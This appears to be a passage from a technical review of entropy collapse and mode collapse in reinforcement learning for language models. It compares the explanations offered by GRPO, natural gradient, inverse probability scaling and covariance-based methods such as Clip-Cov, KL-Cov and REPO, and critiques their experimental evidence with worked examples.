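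Larger steps make commitment more likely. In a problem with two actions, rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, the share of 100 natural-gradient runs that ended on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% and then 22% as the step size increased. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proved that sampled natural gradient converges to an optimal policy if the baseline is the policy's expected reward and rewards contain no noise.

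Ordinary softmax policy gradient is safer. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that when the policy makes a single choice, the method almost surely concentrates on a best action, even with a constant learning rate, because the gradient noise fades as the policy concentrates. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the guarantee to any constant learning rate, however large.

These guarantees cover reward but not the variety of answers. If A and B are equally correct, a policy that always answers A is globally optimal. The convergence analysis in *On the Global Convergence Rates* has the same limitation. When several actions are optimal, Mei and colleagues track only their total probability, not how the policy divides it among them.

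### Is expected reward the cause?

Researchers disagree about which part of training causes the collapse. Sinha, Elango and Liu argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing expected reward makes it inevitable, even with perfect exploration and no noise. They state in the abstract that the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards, regardless of the optimization algorithm. But they derive their theorem for plain gradient ascent on softmax logits, and it gives a different expression, π(i)A(i) − π(j)A(j).

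The two statements conflict when rewards are equal. If the change in the log ratio depended only on the reward difference, equally rewarded answers would keep their ratio. Natural gradient behaves this way with exact gradients, and it maximizes the same expected reward. The probability factor that favours the likelier answer comes from the update rule, so the objective alone is not enough to cause collapse among equally correct answers.

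The expected-reward objective does nothing to restore a ratio that has drifted, which is why Lochab and colleagues call it indifferent. If rewards differ even slightly, any method that fully maximizes this objective, including natural gradient, puts all probability on the best answers. Making probabilities proportional to rewards therefore requires a different objective.

Sinha and colleagues aim for exactly that. *Inverse probability scaling* divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which the gradient treats as a constant. The average logit change becomes

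Δz(i) = η × ( r(i) − π(i) × Σ r(k) )

This is zero when each probability is proportional to its reward, and Sinha and colleagues prove that, for non-negative rewards, exact gradients converge to that point. The scaled objective has the same value for every policy that gives all outcomes some probability, since π(i) × r(i)/π(i) is r(i). The method still works because its gradient is computed with the scaled reward held constant, which makes the update ordinary gradient ascent on a different objective, Σ r(i) log π(i).

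In practice, the algorithm estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. Suppose a group contains six draws of A and two of B, all correct. The scaled rewards are 1.33 for A and 4 for B, with an average of 2 across the group, so A gets a negative advantage despite being correct. Standard GRPO would give every draw zero advantage. The scaling has no effect if every answer in a group is worded differently and counts as its own outcome, because all the frequencies are then equal.

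Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems whose valid answers can all be listed. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, and measured the share of valid answers it found. The method raised this share over GRPO's from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. In a small grid world, two outcomes had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus almost always ended up at the first, while the scaled version reached both about equally often.

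These improvements are large, but they do not show what causes the drift, because a method that favours rare answers can counteract it whether it comes from the update rule or the objective. The experiments did not include natural gradient, which would have been a more informative comparison.

### Is the advantage update the cause?

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, attribute mode collapse to the way policy-gradient methods calculate advantages. They argue that a single fixed reward can produce unlimited reinforcement. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. Each word starts with a probability of 50%. The algorithm calculates the advantage by subtracting an estimate of the state's value from the reward, then adds the advantage to the sampled word's logit.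 The value estimate starts at zero and then takes the value of the latest reward.

Their alternative, *action-conditioned TD error*, compares the reward with an estimate for the word itself. (TD, or temporal difference, refers to the gap between successive value estimates.) Once the algorithm has learned a word's reward, that word no longer produces any update:

| Word drawn | Advantage, standard | Probability of "wedding" | Advantage, variant | Probability of "wedding" |
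|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| party | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| party | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.62 |
| wedding | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.62 |

Under the standard rule, the logit of "wedding" grows without limit. Under the variant, each word's logit rises by its reward and then stops.

The variant is more closely linked to the tilted optimum than the post makes explicit. Suppose the estimate for a word closes a fraction α of the remaining gap after each draw. The successive advantages r, (1 − α)r, (1 − α)²r and so on then add up to r/α. If the policy's learning rate is 1, the final probabilities are proportional to the starting probabilities times exp(r/α). This is the tilted optimum with β = α, reached without any KL penalty. However, reaching it requires drawing every answer many times, which is unrealistic for the long tail of answers a language model might write.

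The four update rules have very different effects on equally correct answers. The table below shows these effects for the earlier example, where A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and only C is wrong. It gives average changes without sampling noise, and for the variant it uses α = 1 and starts all estimates at zero.

| Update rule | First change in the log ratio of A to B | Final ratio of A to B |
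|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | +0.08η | Unlimited |
| Natural gradient | 0 | 3 |
| Inverse probability scaling | −0.80η | 1 |
| Action-conditioned variant | +0.40η at first, reversed later | 3 |

Natural gradient also poses a difficulty for Turner and Einhorn's argument. Here too, a fixed reward produces unlimited reinforcement, since the logits of A and B keep rising relative to C's, yet the ratio between A and B is preserved on average. Unlimited reinforcement explains why a policy becomes deterministic when one answer has the highest reward, but it does not by itself explain why one of two equally rewarded answers wins.

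The experimental support for the variant is weak. Einhorn trained a three-layer transformer to play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly learned to alternate between cooperation and defection, which was the best strategy. The variant kept a mixed strategy, but its results differed between runs and depended on implementation details. Over 10,000 epochs it drifted slowly, possibly towards the predicted probabilities or towards choosing at random. A planned comparison on pretrained language models failed because the models could not learn the text game. Turner notes that later evidence made him think reinforcement learning from human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

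One commenter attributed the oscillating value estimate to its constant learning rate and argued that such oscillation does not cause mode collapse. The rate is 1 in the example, but any fixed rate can prevent convergence. Turner replied that the variant converges even with a constant learning rate. Both points are correct, but in this example policy gradient raises the logit of "wedding" relative to "party" without limit even when the advantages are exact. The oscillation speeds this up but is not necessary for it.

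Another objection is to the goal itself, because a policy that stops at the variant's probabilities keeps choosing answers already known to be worse. With rewards of 1 and 0, equal starting probabilities and α = 1, it would still be wrong 27% of the time. A smaller α reduces the error, just as a smaller β does in the tilted optimum.

The same commenter thought the real problem was insufficient exploration. This is a good explanation for answers that the policy never draws. Exploration also helps natural gradient. *Beyond variance reduction* proved that natural gradient converges to the best action in probability if the algorithm samples every action often enough. But exploration does not remove the drift in ordinary policy gradient. If an algorithm draws answers from a more even distribution and reweights them correctly, the average update doesn't change, so A still gains on B.

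## Measurements of entropy and covariance in language model training

In ordinary training runs, entropy falls fastest at the start, when accuracy also rises fastest. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. They drew eight answers per prompt and discarded prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures had reached 94% and 93%.

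### Entropy as a predictor of accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that a curve with two constants relates validation accuracy R to the average token entropy H in each run:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Accuracy peaks at b − a, when entropy reaches zero. For example, if a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, accuracy is 43% at an entropy of 0.3 nats, 48% at 0.1 nats and 50% at zero. They interpret this to mean that the model trades entropy for accuracy and stops improving when it has no entropy left.

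They fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. At the final step, the error was 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. The algorithms GRPO, RLOO and PRIME produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

These errors are small, but the curve does not include training time, so calculating the accuracy at a later step requires the entropy at that step. Only the accuracy ceiling can be predicted without a later measurement. Also, many smooth curves will fit two quantities that change quickly together and then level off together, whether or not one affects the other.

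Part of the relationship may come from averaging over correct and wrong answers. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters under six objectives. At all 12 endpoints they report, wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones. The average token entropy for a prompt is the success rate times the entropy of correct answers, plus the failure rate times the entropy of wrong ones. If correct answers average 0.3 nats per token and wrong ones 0.5, raising the success rate from 40% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.42 to 0.34 nats, although neither kind of answer has become more predictable. Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because entropy in the runs by Cui and colleagues fell almost to zero.

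Cui and colleagues accept that their curve may not be universal, since other researchers had seen different entropy patterns with other models or with off-policy data. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues found that entropy is a poor guide to accuracy on most benchmarks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation would be −1 if accuracy always rose when entropy fell. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy lay between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks. It was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation on IF-Eval was −0.83.

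These correlations compare models trained with different variants of GRPO, some of which deliberately raise entropy, whereas the curve follows a single training run without such an intervention. Both results can therefore be true. If entropy fell because accuracy rose, or if something else caused both changes, preventing the fall in entropy would not necessarily prevent the gains in accuracy. In one run, an entropy bonus kept entropy near its starting value of 0.37 nats, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition still rose higher than in the run without the bonus.

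Entropy can also fall with little gain in accuracy. Jin and colleagues compared one update per batch of samples with four. The final entropy was 0.118 nats with one update and 0.018 with four, but average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was similar (44.1% and 45.0%). The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 tries was 74.4% with one update and 71.3% with four.

### Covariance and entropy over a whole run

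To test the covariance formula, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on fresh samples. They treated the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. Within each prompt's group of answers, they calculated the covariance between an answer's log-probability and the product of its probability and advantage, then averaged it over the batch. They divided each answer's log-probability by the answer's length.

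Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens keeps the numbers manageable, since a 500-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token has a total of −150. But it also changes what the test measures, because the formula for whole answers uses the undivided log-probability and predicts the entropy over whole answers, while Cui and colleagues compared their covariance with changes in the average entropy per token.

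The two curves had similar shapes. The covariance was large while entropy fell quickly, then settled at a lower level as the decline slowed. It stayed positive throughout, consistent with the continued fall in entropy. Cui and colleagues describe the match as exact in their abstract, but their evidence is that the two plotted curves look similar, and they report no correlation coefficient.

They also grouped the prompts by difficulty. Easier prompts, on which the model was more often right, had higher covariances than harder ones.

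### A few extreme tokens

For individual tokens, Cui and colleagues used a different quantity. They took the token's log-probability minus the batch average and multiplied it by the token's advantage minus the batch average. This is the natural-gradient version, without the extra probability factor. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, its values were very uneven. The last column, calculated from theirs, multiplies each mean by the share of tokens:

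| Tokens with the highest values | Mean value | Contribution to the overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 | 0.001 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 | 0.006 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 | 0.028 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 | 0.070 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 | 0.076 |
| All tokens | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the outliers play a dominant part in entropy collapse. The top 0.02% of values contribute more than a third of the overall mean. But the top half contributes 25 times the overall mean, so the bottom half must contribute about −0.073 to it. These two contributions nearly cancel, and the table does not show how extreme the negative values are.

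Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Extreme Tokens*, measured the positive and negative extremes of token covariance in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The values were 11.52 and −13.62 for the most extreme 0.01% of tokens, and 3.32 and −3.34 for the most extreme 1%. The tokens that should lower entropy most are therefore matched by others that should raise it by about as much.

The positive outliers probably come from low-probability tokens in wrong answers. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so a likely token can lie above the batch average by no more than the average surprise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with about 0.37 nats per token, and the largest GRPO advantage in a group of eight is 2.65, so a likely token in a correct answer would reach a value of only about 1. A value of 5.654 therefore almost certainly comes from an unlikely token in a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues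 also found that positive values were more concentrated in a few extreme tokens in failed answers than in successful ones.

### Weak agreement from step to step

Jin and colleagues compared covariance and entropy step by step during training. They recorded the policy-gradient and natural-gradient covariances in five GRPO set-ups with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including some that trained only on tokens with positive advantages or only on those with negative advantages. The rank correlations between each covariance and the fall in entropy were generally small.

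Two curves can look similar even when their step-to-step correlation is weak. Suppose the covariance and the fall in entropy are both larger in the first 200 of 2,400 steps than at any later step, but fluctuate independently within those 200 steps and within the other 2,200. The smoothed curves would look alike, since both start high and then level off. But the rank correlation over all steps would be only 0.23, because 11 of every 12 steps are in the flat part.

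Changes at individual steps are also hard to measure. A fall of 0.3 nats over 200 steps averages 0.0015 nats per step. If each entropy value comes from a new batch of prompts, as in Cui and colleagues' work, differences between the prompts can easily hide a change of that size. The covariance is noisy too. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a batch contained 4,096 answers, and all the tokens in an answer shared one advantage, so millions of tokens provided only a few thousand separate advantages.

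The similar trends fit the theory, but many other quantities also start high and decline during training. The correlations are weak, so the measured covariances are poor predictors of what happens at a single step. It is unclear from these correlations whether the cause is noise, the way the researchers estimated the covariance, or a failure of the theory's assumptions.

Jin and colleagues blame the optimizer, since they trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, rather than the plain gradient steps the theory assumes. Researchers could test this by measuring the correlations again with plain steps. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain stochastic gradient descent performs surprisingly well in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

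Hao and colleagues argue instead that the token measure used by Cui and colleagues fails because it pools tokens from contexts with very different entropies. In GRPO runs with three models, the measure's rank correlation with the actual entropy change at individual tokens was only 0.04 to 0.08. Hao and colleagues' own estimate, which compares each token with the entropy of its context, reached 0.61 to 0.72.

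Suppose a token has a probability of 0.3 and seven alternatives have 0.1 each. The entropy in this context is 1.97 nats and the token's surprise is 1.20 nats, so the token is more likely than average for its context. Rewarding it therefore lowers the entropy. But if the average surprise in the batch is 0.3 nats, the same token counts as less likely than average in the pooled measure, which wrongly predicts that the entropy will rise.

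The estimate by Hao and colleagues also assumes plain gradient steps and independent logits. If their runs used Adam, as most GRPO training does, the optimizer is unlikely to be the main reason the pooled measure failed at the token level. The optimizer could still weaken the step-by-step correlations that Jin and colleagues measured.

Yu and colleagues tested the general formula, which uses the actual change in every logit and does not depend on the optimizer. The covariance over the whole vocabulary correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between neighbouring checkpoints in 95.5% of cases, excluding those where training had failed. The first-order approximation therefore usually gets the direction right in these models, even across the many updates between two checkpoints. But the test needs the logits after training, so it cannot explain why they changed.

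| Test | Covariance | Entropy change | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Whole answers, within each prompt | Over a run | Similar trends |
| Jin and colleagues | Log-probabilities and advantages of sampled tokens | At each step | Generally small rank correlations |
| Hao and colleagues, pooled measure | Sampled tokens, compared with the batch average | At individual tokens | Rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08 |
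| Hao and colleagues, own estimate | Sampled tokens, compared with their own context | At individual tokens | Rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Yu and colleagues | Whole vocabulary, actual logit changes | Between checkpoints | Correct direction in 95.5% of cases |

The formula almost always gives the right direction for the entropy change when the logit changes are known. Predicting those changes from a batch of sampled advantages is much harder, so this step seems to be the main source of error.

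GRPO trains only on the answers, so in a tabular policy the predictions for the words of a prompt would never change. Jin and colleagues found that the entropy of these predictions fell anyway, and fell further on mathematics problems like those in training than on instruction-following prompts. These changes must have come through shared weights, which the tabular theory leaves out.

### Why the covariance is usually positive

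Within each prompt, GRPO's advantages average to zero, so it is not obvious why its updates should lower entropy more often than they raise it. For rewards of 0 and 1, a short calculation gives the condition. Let p be the share of correct answers. A correct answer then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). Multiplying each advantage by the log-probability and averaging gives

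Cov(log π, A) = √(p(1 − p)) × (mean log π of correct answers − mean log π of wrong answers)

The covariance is positive exactly when the model's correct answers have a higher average log-probability than its wrong ones. Cui and colleagues attribute the high covariance early in training to good calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its chance of being right.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, found that answers with positive advantages had higher average log-probabilities than those with negative advantages throughout the training of Qwen3-4B-Base. They conclude that this is why GRPO lowers entropy even though its advantages average to zero. Jin and colleagues likewise found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave higher probabilities to correct answers than to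 incorrect ones.

With between one and seven correct answers in a group of eight, √(p(1 − p)) lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the average of 0.003 that Cui and colleagues measured corresponds to a difference of only about 0.006 to 0.009 nats per token. Over 500 tokens, a difference of 0.006 nats per token adds up to 3 nats, which makes the whole answer about 20 times as likely.

The formula also helps explain why easier prompts have higher covariances. The factor √(p(1 − p)) is the same for success rates of 25% and 75%, so it cannot account for the difference in covariance between them. The difference must arise because the model separates correct answers from wrong ones more clearly on the easier prompts, or because the extra probability factor in the measure by Cui and colleagues gives these prompts more weight.

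However, the formula for token entropy uses the covariance within each context, which need not be positive even when correct answers have higher average log-probabilities. Suppose the first token decides whether an answer is correct, and later tokens have an average log-probability of −0.1 after a good opening and −0.5 after a bad one. If half the answers are correct, the pooled covariance for the later tokens is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But no later token affects the reward, so the covariance in each of these contexts is zero. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in wrong answers, which suggests that such differences between contexts account for some of the positive pooled values.

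### Growing confidence in wrong answers

GRPO also makes models more confident in wrong answers. Jin and colleagues found that the average log-probability per token was higher after training for both correct and wrong answers, and that the gap between the two narrowed. An entropy bonus weakened this effect, and an entropy penalty strengthened it.

The rise in log-probabilities follows partly from the fall in entropy. When a model samples answers from its own unmodified probabilities, the average surprise of the sampled tokens equals its average token entropy, so lower entropy means higher log-probabilities. The more informative finding is that log-probabilities also rise for wrong answers and the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks, which makes the model's confidence a worse guide to whether an answer is right.

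A narrower gap also reduces the covariance, by the formula above. This fits the run by Cui and colleagues, in which the covariance declined but stayed positive. The narrowing also means that the updates that lower entropy gradually weaken the calibration that causes them to lower it.

### Rising entropy in agents

Entropy can rise again after it falls. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained language models as agents that act over many turns. The tasks included household chores in AlfWorld, a text-based environment, and purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Entropy fell, rose sharply, subsided and rose again. These cycles appeared across several Qwen and Llama models and with two training algorithms.

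They explain the cycle in three phases. In the first phase, the agent mainly learns the required format for its actions, which lowers entropy because probability moves from a wide variety of invalid attempts to a smaller set of valid ones.

By then, correct and wrong attempts have similar internal representations, so their gradients point in similar directions and penalizing a wrong attempt also makes correct ones less likely. Suppose a correct attempt has an advantage of 1 and a wrong one has an advantage of −1. If the squared length of the correct attempt's gradient is 2 and its inner product with the wrong attempt's gradient is 3, the update changes the correct attempt's log-probability by 2 − 3 = −1, times the step size, so the correct attempt becomes less likely despite its positive advantage.

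Valid attempts are now the likely ones. When their log-probabilities fall relative to those of unlikely attempts, the covariance between log-probability and its change is negative. Entropy therefore rises, by the covariance formula with whole attempts as actions. The agent then tries more varied actions, so the attempts become less alike and the interference weakens. This allows training to concentrate probability on correct attempts until the attempts become too similar again.

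The evidence for a negative covariance is indirect. Li, Im and Li infer it from a fall in the average log-probability of valid attempts during training. But once nearly all sampled attempts are valid, this average nearly equals the negative of the entropy over whole attempts, so it must fall whenever that entropy rises. Their gradient measurements are more independent evidence. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, wrong attempts interfered with the rest of the group more strongly just before a rise in entropy than just after it.

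When entropy rose in these runs, the agents repeated sentences more often and chose product attributes that did not appear on the page, so higher entropy did not mean useful exploration. Some of these habits persisted after entropy fell, because attempts containing them could still succeed and earn a reward. In one WebShop run with a 1-billion-parameter model, the reward collapsed to zero after entropy rose.

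Entropy can also swing when a model answers single questions, although Li, Im and Li regard the cycles as distinctive of agents. In *Taming Extreme Tokens*, entropy under ordinary GRPO on mathematics problems was low at step 150 and high at step 200. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell during both the low and the high phase, from 85.0% at step 100 to 82.0% at step 150 and 79.8% at step 200.

Not all agents follow the cycle either. *Agent-World* (2026) reports fairly steady entropy growth alongside rising rewards when models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use tools in many different environments. *Long-MDR* (2026) instead reports a sharp drop in entropy in research agents that use tools over more than 75 turns. The drop occurred while the reward was still below the level it later reached, and some collapsed agents kept calling tools but repeated nearly identical searches.

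## Training experiments that alter the covariance

If the covariance between log-probability and advantage drives the decline in entropy, weakening the updates that make the covariance large should slow the decline. Cui and colleagues tested this with two variants of GRPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which change the updates on a tiny fraction of tokens. Other researchers have since repeated the test, dropped different tokens for comparison and built new methods on the same formula.

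### How Clip-Cov and KL-Cov work

Both methods start from the token score that Cui and colleagues measured in ordinary runs:

score = (log π − batch mean of log π) × (A − batch mean of A)

Suppose the log-probabilities average −0.3 and the advantages average zero. A token with probability 0.99 in a correct answer with advantage 1.73 scores 0.5. A token with probability 0.01 in a wrong answer with advantage −0.58 scores 2.5.

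Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens with covariance scores between 1 and 5 and removes them from the gradient. The selected tokens make up 0.02% of all tokens in the batch.

KL-Cov selects the tokens with the highest covariance scores, 0.2% of the batch for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one. It keeps them in the gradient but penalizes moving their log-probabilities away from their values at sampling time. Because the penalty compares the policy with the model from a few updates ago rather than with the reference model, it slows change without pulling the policy back to its starting point.

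The highest scores belong mainly to unlikely tokens in wrong answers, so Clip-Cov mostly selects these rather than the likely, rewarded tokens that usually illustrate the mechanism. With groups of eight, a likely token in a correct answer can score 1 only if the average surprise in the batch is at least 0.38 nats. Below that level, Clip-Cov cancels only penalties on unlikely tokens in wrong answers.

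Penalizing rare options also lowers entropy, and each penalty has a large effect. If two options have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, penalizing one draw of the rare option changes the entropy 99 times as much as rewarding one draw of the common option with an advantage of equal size, but the common option is drawn 99 times as often.

At the first training step, Cui and colleagues measured an overall mean covariance score of 0.003, to which the top 0.2% of tokens contributed 0.006. These scores suggest that if KL-Cov cancelled those tokens' updates completely, the remaining covariance would be negative and entropy should rise. The tokens that Clip-Cov drops contribute only about 0.0003, so it should slow the decline by about a tenth.

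### Higher entropy and higher accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, with eight updates on each batch of samples. When entropy under plain GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. The models also wrote longer answers. Dropping more tokens in Clip-Cov, or increasing the penalty in KL-Cov, raised entropy further. This graded response is better evidence of causation than the similar curves in ordinary runs.

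Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks also rose:

| Model | GRPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

KL-Cov's gains were 2.0 and 6.4 points. The published averages differ slightly from the plain means of the seven scores. With plain means, KL-Cov's gains are unchanged, but Clip-Cov's are 2.7 and 5.5 points, which puts Clip-Cov ahead at 7B.

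The two AIME competitions, with 30 problems each, account for 4.2 points of KL-Cov's 6.4-point gain at 32B. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, KL-Cov gained only 0.4 points. GRPO with a higher upper clipping bound, a simpler way to raise entropy, averaged 38.8% and 47.2%.

Clip-Cov has also worked outside mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes an agent whose entropy other methods had failed to control. With Clip-Cov at its original settings, entropy oscillated and then settled into a band that fell slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64.

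Yu and colleagues, who trained each model once per method, got less consistent results. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy of six methods but one of the lowest final entropies. At 7 billion, Clip-Cov's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered, as answers grew to the length limit and stopped containing a final result in the required format. Once nearly every answer was wrong, most updates had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to drop.

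### Entropy bonuses and reference penalties

One older, simpler way to control entropy in reinforcement learning is the entropy bonus. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than other baselines.

A KL penalty towards the reference model also stabilized entropy, but accuracy fell. Such a penalty should reduce accuracy somewhat if β is large enough, because the tilted optimum then leaves some probability on wrong answers. In the three-answer example at the start, wrong answers keep 17% of the probability at β = 0.5. Lower accuracy alone therefore does not show that the penalized run failed to reach the optimum of its penalized objective.

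Part of the problem with the entropy bonus is its fixed coefficient. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin and colleagues used a rule from earlier work that raises the coefficient when entropy is below a target and lowers it when entropy is above it. With this rule, an entropy bonus did about as well as Clip-Cov on average accuracy.

### Training on only rewarded or only penalized tokens

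Jin and colleagues also compared Clip-Cov and KL-Cov with cruder interventions on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One run trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and another only on tokens with advantages of zero or less. A third run, called random clipping, dropped the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov but chose them at random from those with positive advantages.

All these runs made four updates per batch. Avg@64 is the average accuracy over 64 answers per problem, and both accuracy columns are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

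| Training method | Final entropy | Avg@64 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Non-negative advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Non-positive advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Random clipping | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |

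Training only on rewarded tokens led to the lowest entropy and left Pass@64 slightly below the base model's. Training only on penalized tokens raised entropy well above its starting value of 0.37. The entropy result held for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where entropy ended at 0.028 with rewarded tokens only and 2.18 with penalized tokens only.

Jin and colleagues attribute the contrast to sampling frequency. Likely tokens make up most of any answer, so rewarding an answer makes those tokens more likely, and penalizing it makes them less likely. They conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse.

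This explanation leaves out that drawing an unlikely token moves the logits further. With fresh samples and rewards of 0 and 1, the average gradient for a prompt points in the same direction whether it is computed from the correct answers or the wrong ones. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, draws of the correct answers A and B change the three logits by an average of 0.024, 0.008 and −0.032, times the learning rate. Draws of the wrong answer C change them by 0.096, 0.032 and −0.128, which is four times as much in the same proportions. Both the correct and the wrong answers should therefore lower entropy on average in this example.

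Something outside that calculation must explain the difference between the two runs, and ratio clipping is a plausible candidate. After the first update on a batch, GRPO stops raising a rewarded token once its probability has grown by 20% and stops lowering a penalized token once its probability has fallen by 20%. Unlikely tokens reach both limits more easily, since a token with probability 0.9 cannot become 20% more likely. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by restricting increases in the probability of unlikely tokens in correct answers, while the lower limit raises entropy by restricting decreases for unlikely tokens in wrong answers.

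*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that both effects occur even when rewards are random. Only the upper clipping limit applies when all advantages are positive, and only the lower limit when all are negative. Clipping could therefore explain a difference in entropy between a run with only positive advantages and one with only negative advantages. Repeating both runs with one update per batch, where clipping has no effect, would test this explanation.

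The experiment still identifies a cause of the entropy collapse when training uses several updates per batch and ordinary clipping. Updates on rewarded tokens, most of which are already likely, reduce entropy, and removing those updates prevents the collapse. The experiment does not show that rewarded tokens would have this effect in every version of policy gradient.

### Is covariance the right target?

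Random clipping is the most direct challenge to Clip-Cov because its average accuracy was only 0.1 points lower, even though it does not use the covariance score. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that reducing the weight of rewarded tokens is effective in itself.

Clip-Cov ended with higher entropy than random clipping, however (0.209 versus 0.058), so choosing tokens by their score does affect entropy. Clip-Cov's Pass@64 was also 2.7 points higher, but three AIME problems account for 2.0 of those points. Its lead over plain GRPO is better supported because it includes gains of 5 points on MATH-500 and 7 on Minerva, which has 272 problems.

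Even the small rise in entropy under random clipping is puzzling. If the run clipped Clip-Cov's usual share of tokens, it dropped one in 5,000, which should hardly change the average gradient. Yet final entropy was three times that of plain GRPO. Either a few tokens have an outsized influence or entropy varies this much between runs.

Hao and colleagues compared the score with actual entropy changes and found that it is also a poor predictor of how much each token lowers entropy. Clip-Cov may still work because high scores pick out unlikely tokens in wrong answers.

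In the pseudo-code by Cui and colleagues, KL-Cov also drops GRPO's ratio clipping for all tokens, not just the selected ones. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, removing clipping alone raised final entropy from 0.018 to 0.067. KL-Cov reached 0.197, so the missing clipping probably explains only part of its effect.

### Newer methods based on the formula

**REPO.** Petrenko and colleagues subtract a multiple of a token's centred log-probability from its advantage:

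new advantage = A − β × (log π + H)

An entropy bonus with coefficient β raises the advantages of unlikely tokens and lowers those of likely ones. For small steps, the bonus changes entropy by β times the learning rate times the squared length of the entropy gradient, which is never negative when β is positive. Unlike the tabular formula, this result also holds when tokens share parameters.

One version of REPO, REPO-D, is mathematically the same as an entropy bonus but saves memory because it needs only the probabilities of sampled tokens. The version tested, REPO-R, makes the correction proportional to the size of the advantage. It strengthens rewards for rare tokens in correct answers and softens penalties for rare tokens in wrong ones. A controller doubles the correction when entropy is below its initial level and halves it when entropy is above that level.

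They trained Qwen3-32B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to complete tasks in various apps. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs:

| Method | Tasks completed | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67% ± 3 | −57% |
| GRPO with adaptive entropy bonus | 71% ± 2 | +27% |
| REPO-R | 73% ± 4 | +7% |
| RLOO with fresh samples | 77% ± 2 | −36% |
| Adaptive asymmetric clipping | 78% ± 2 | +102% |

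REPO-R did better than GRPO, but its lead over the entropy bonus is within the variation between runs. RLOO did better than both while losing more than a third of its entropy. On AIME problems, REPO-R had no clear advantage over GRPO.

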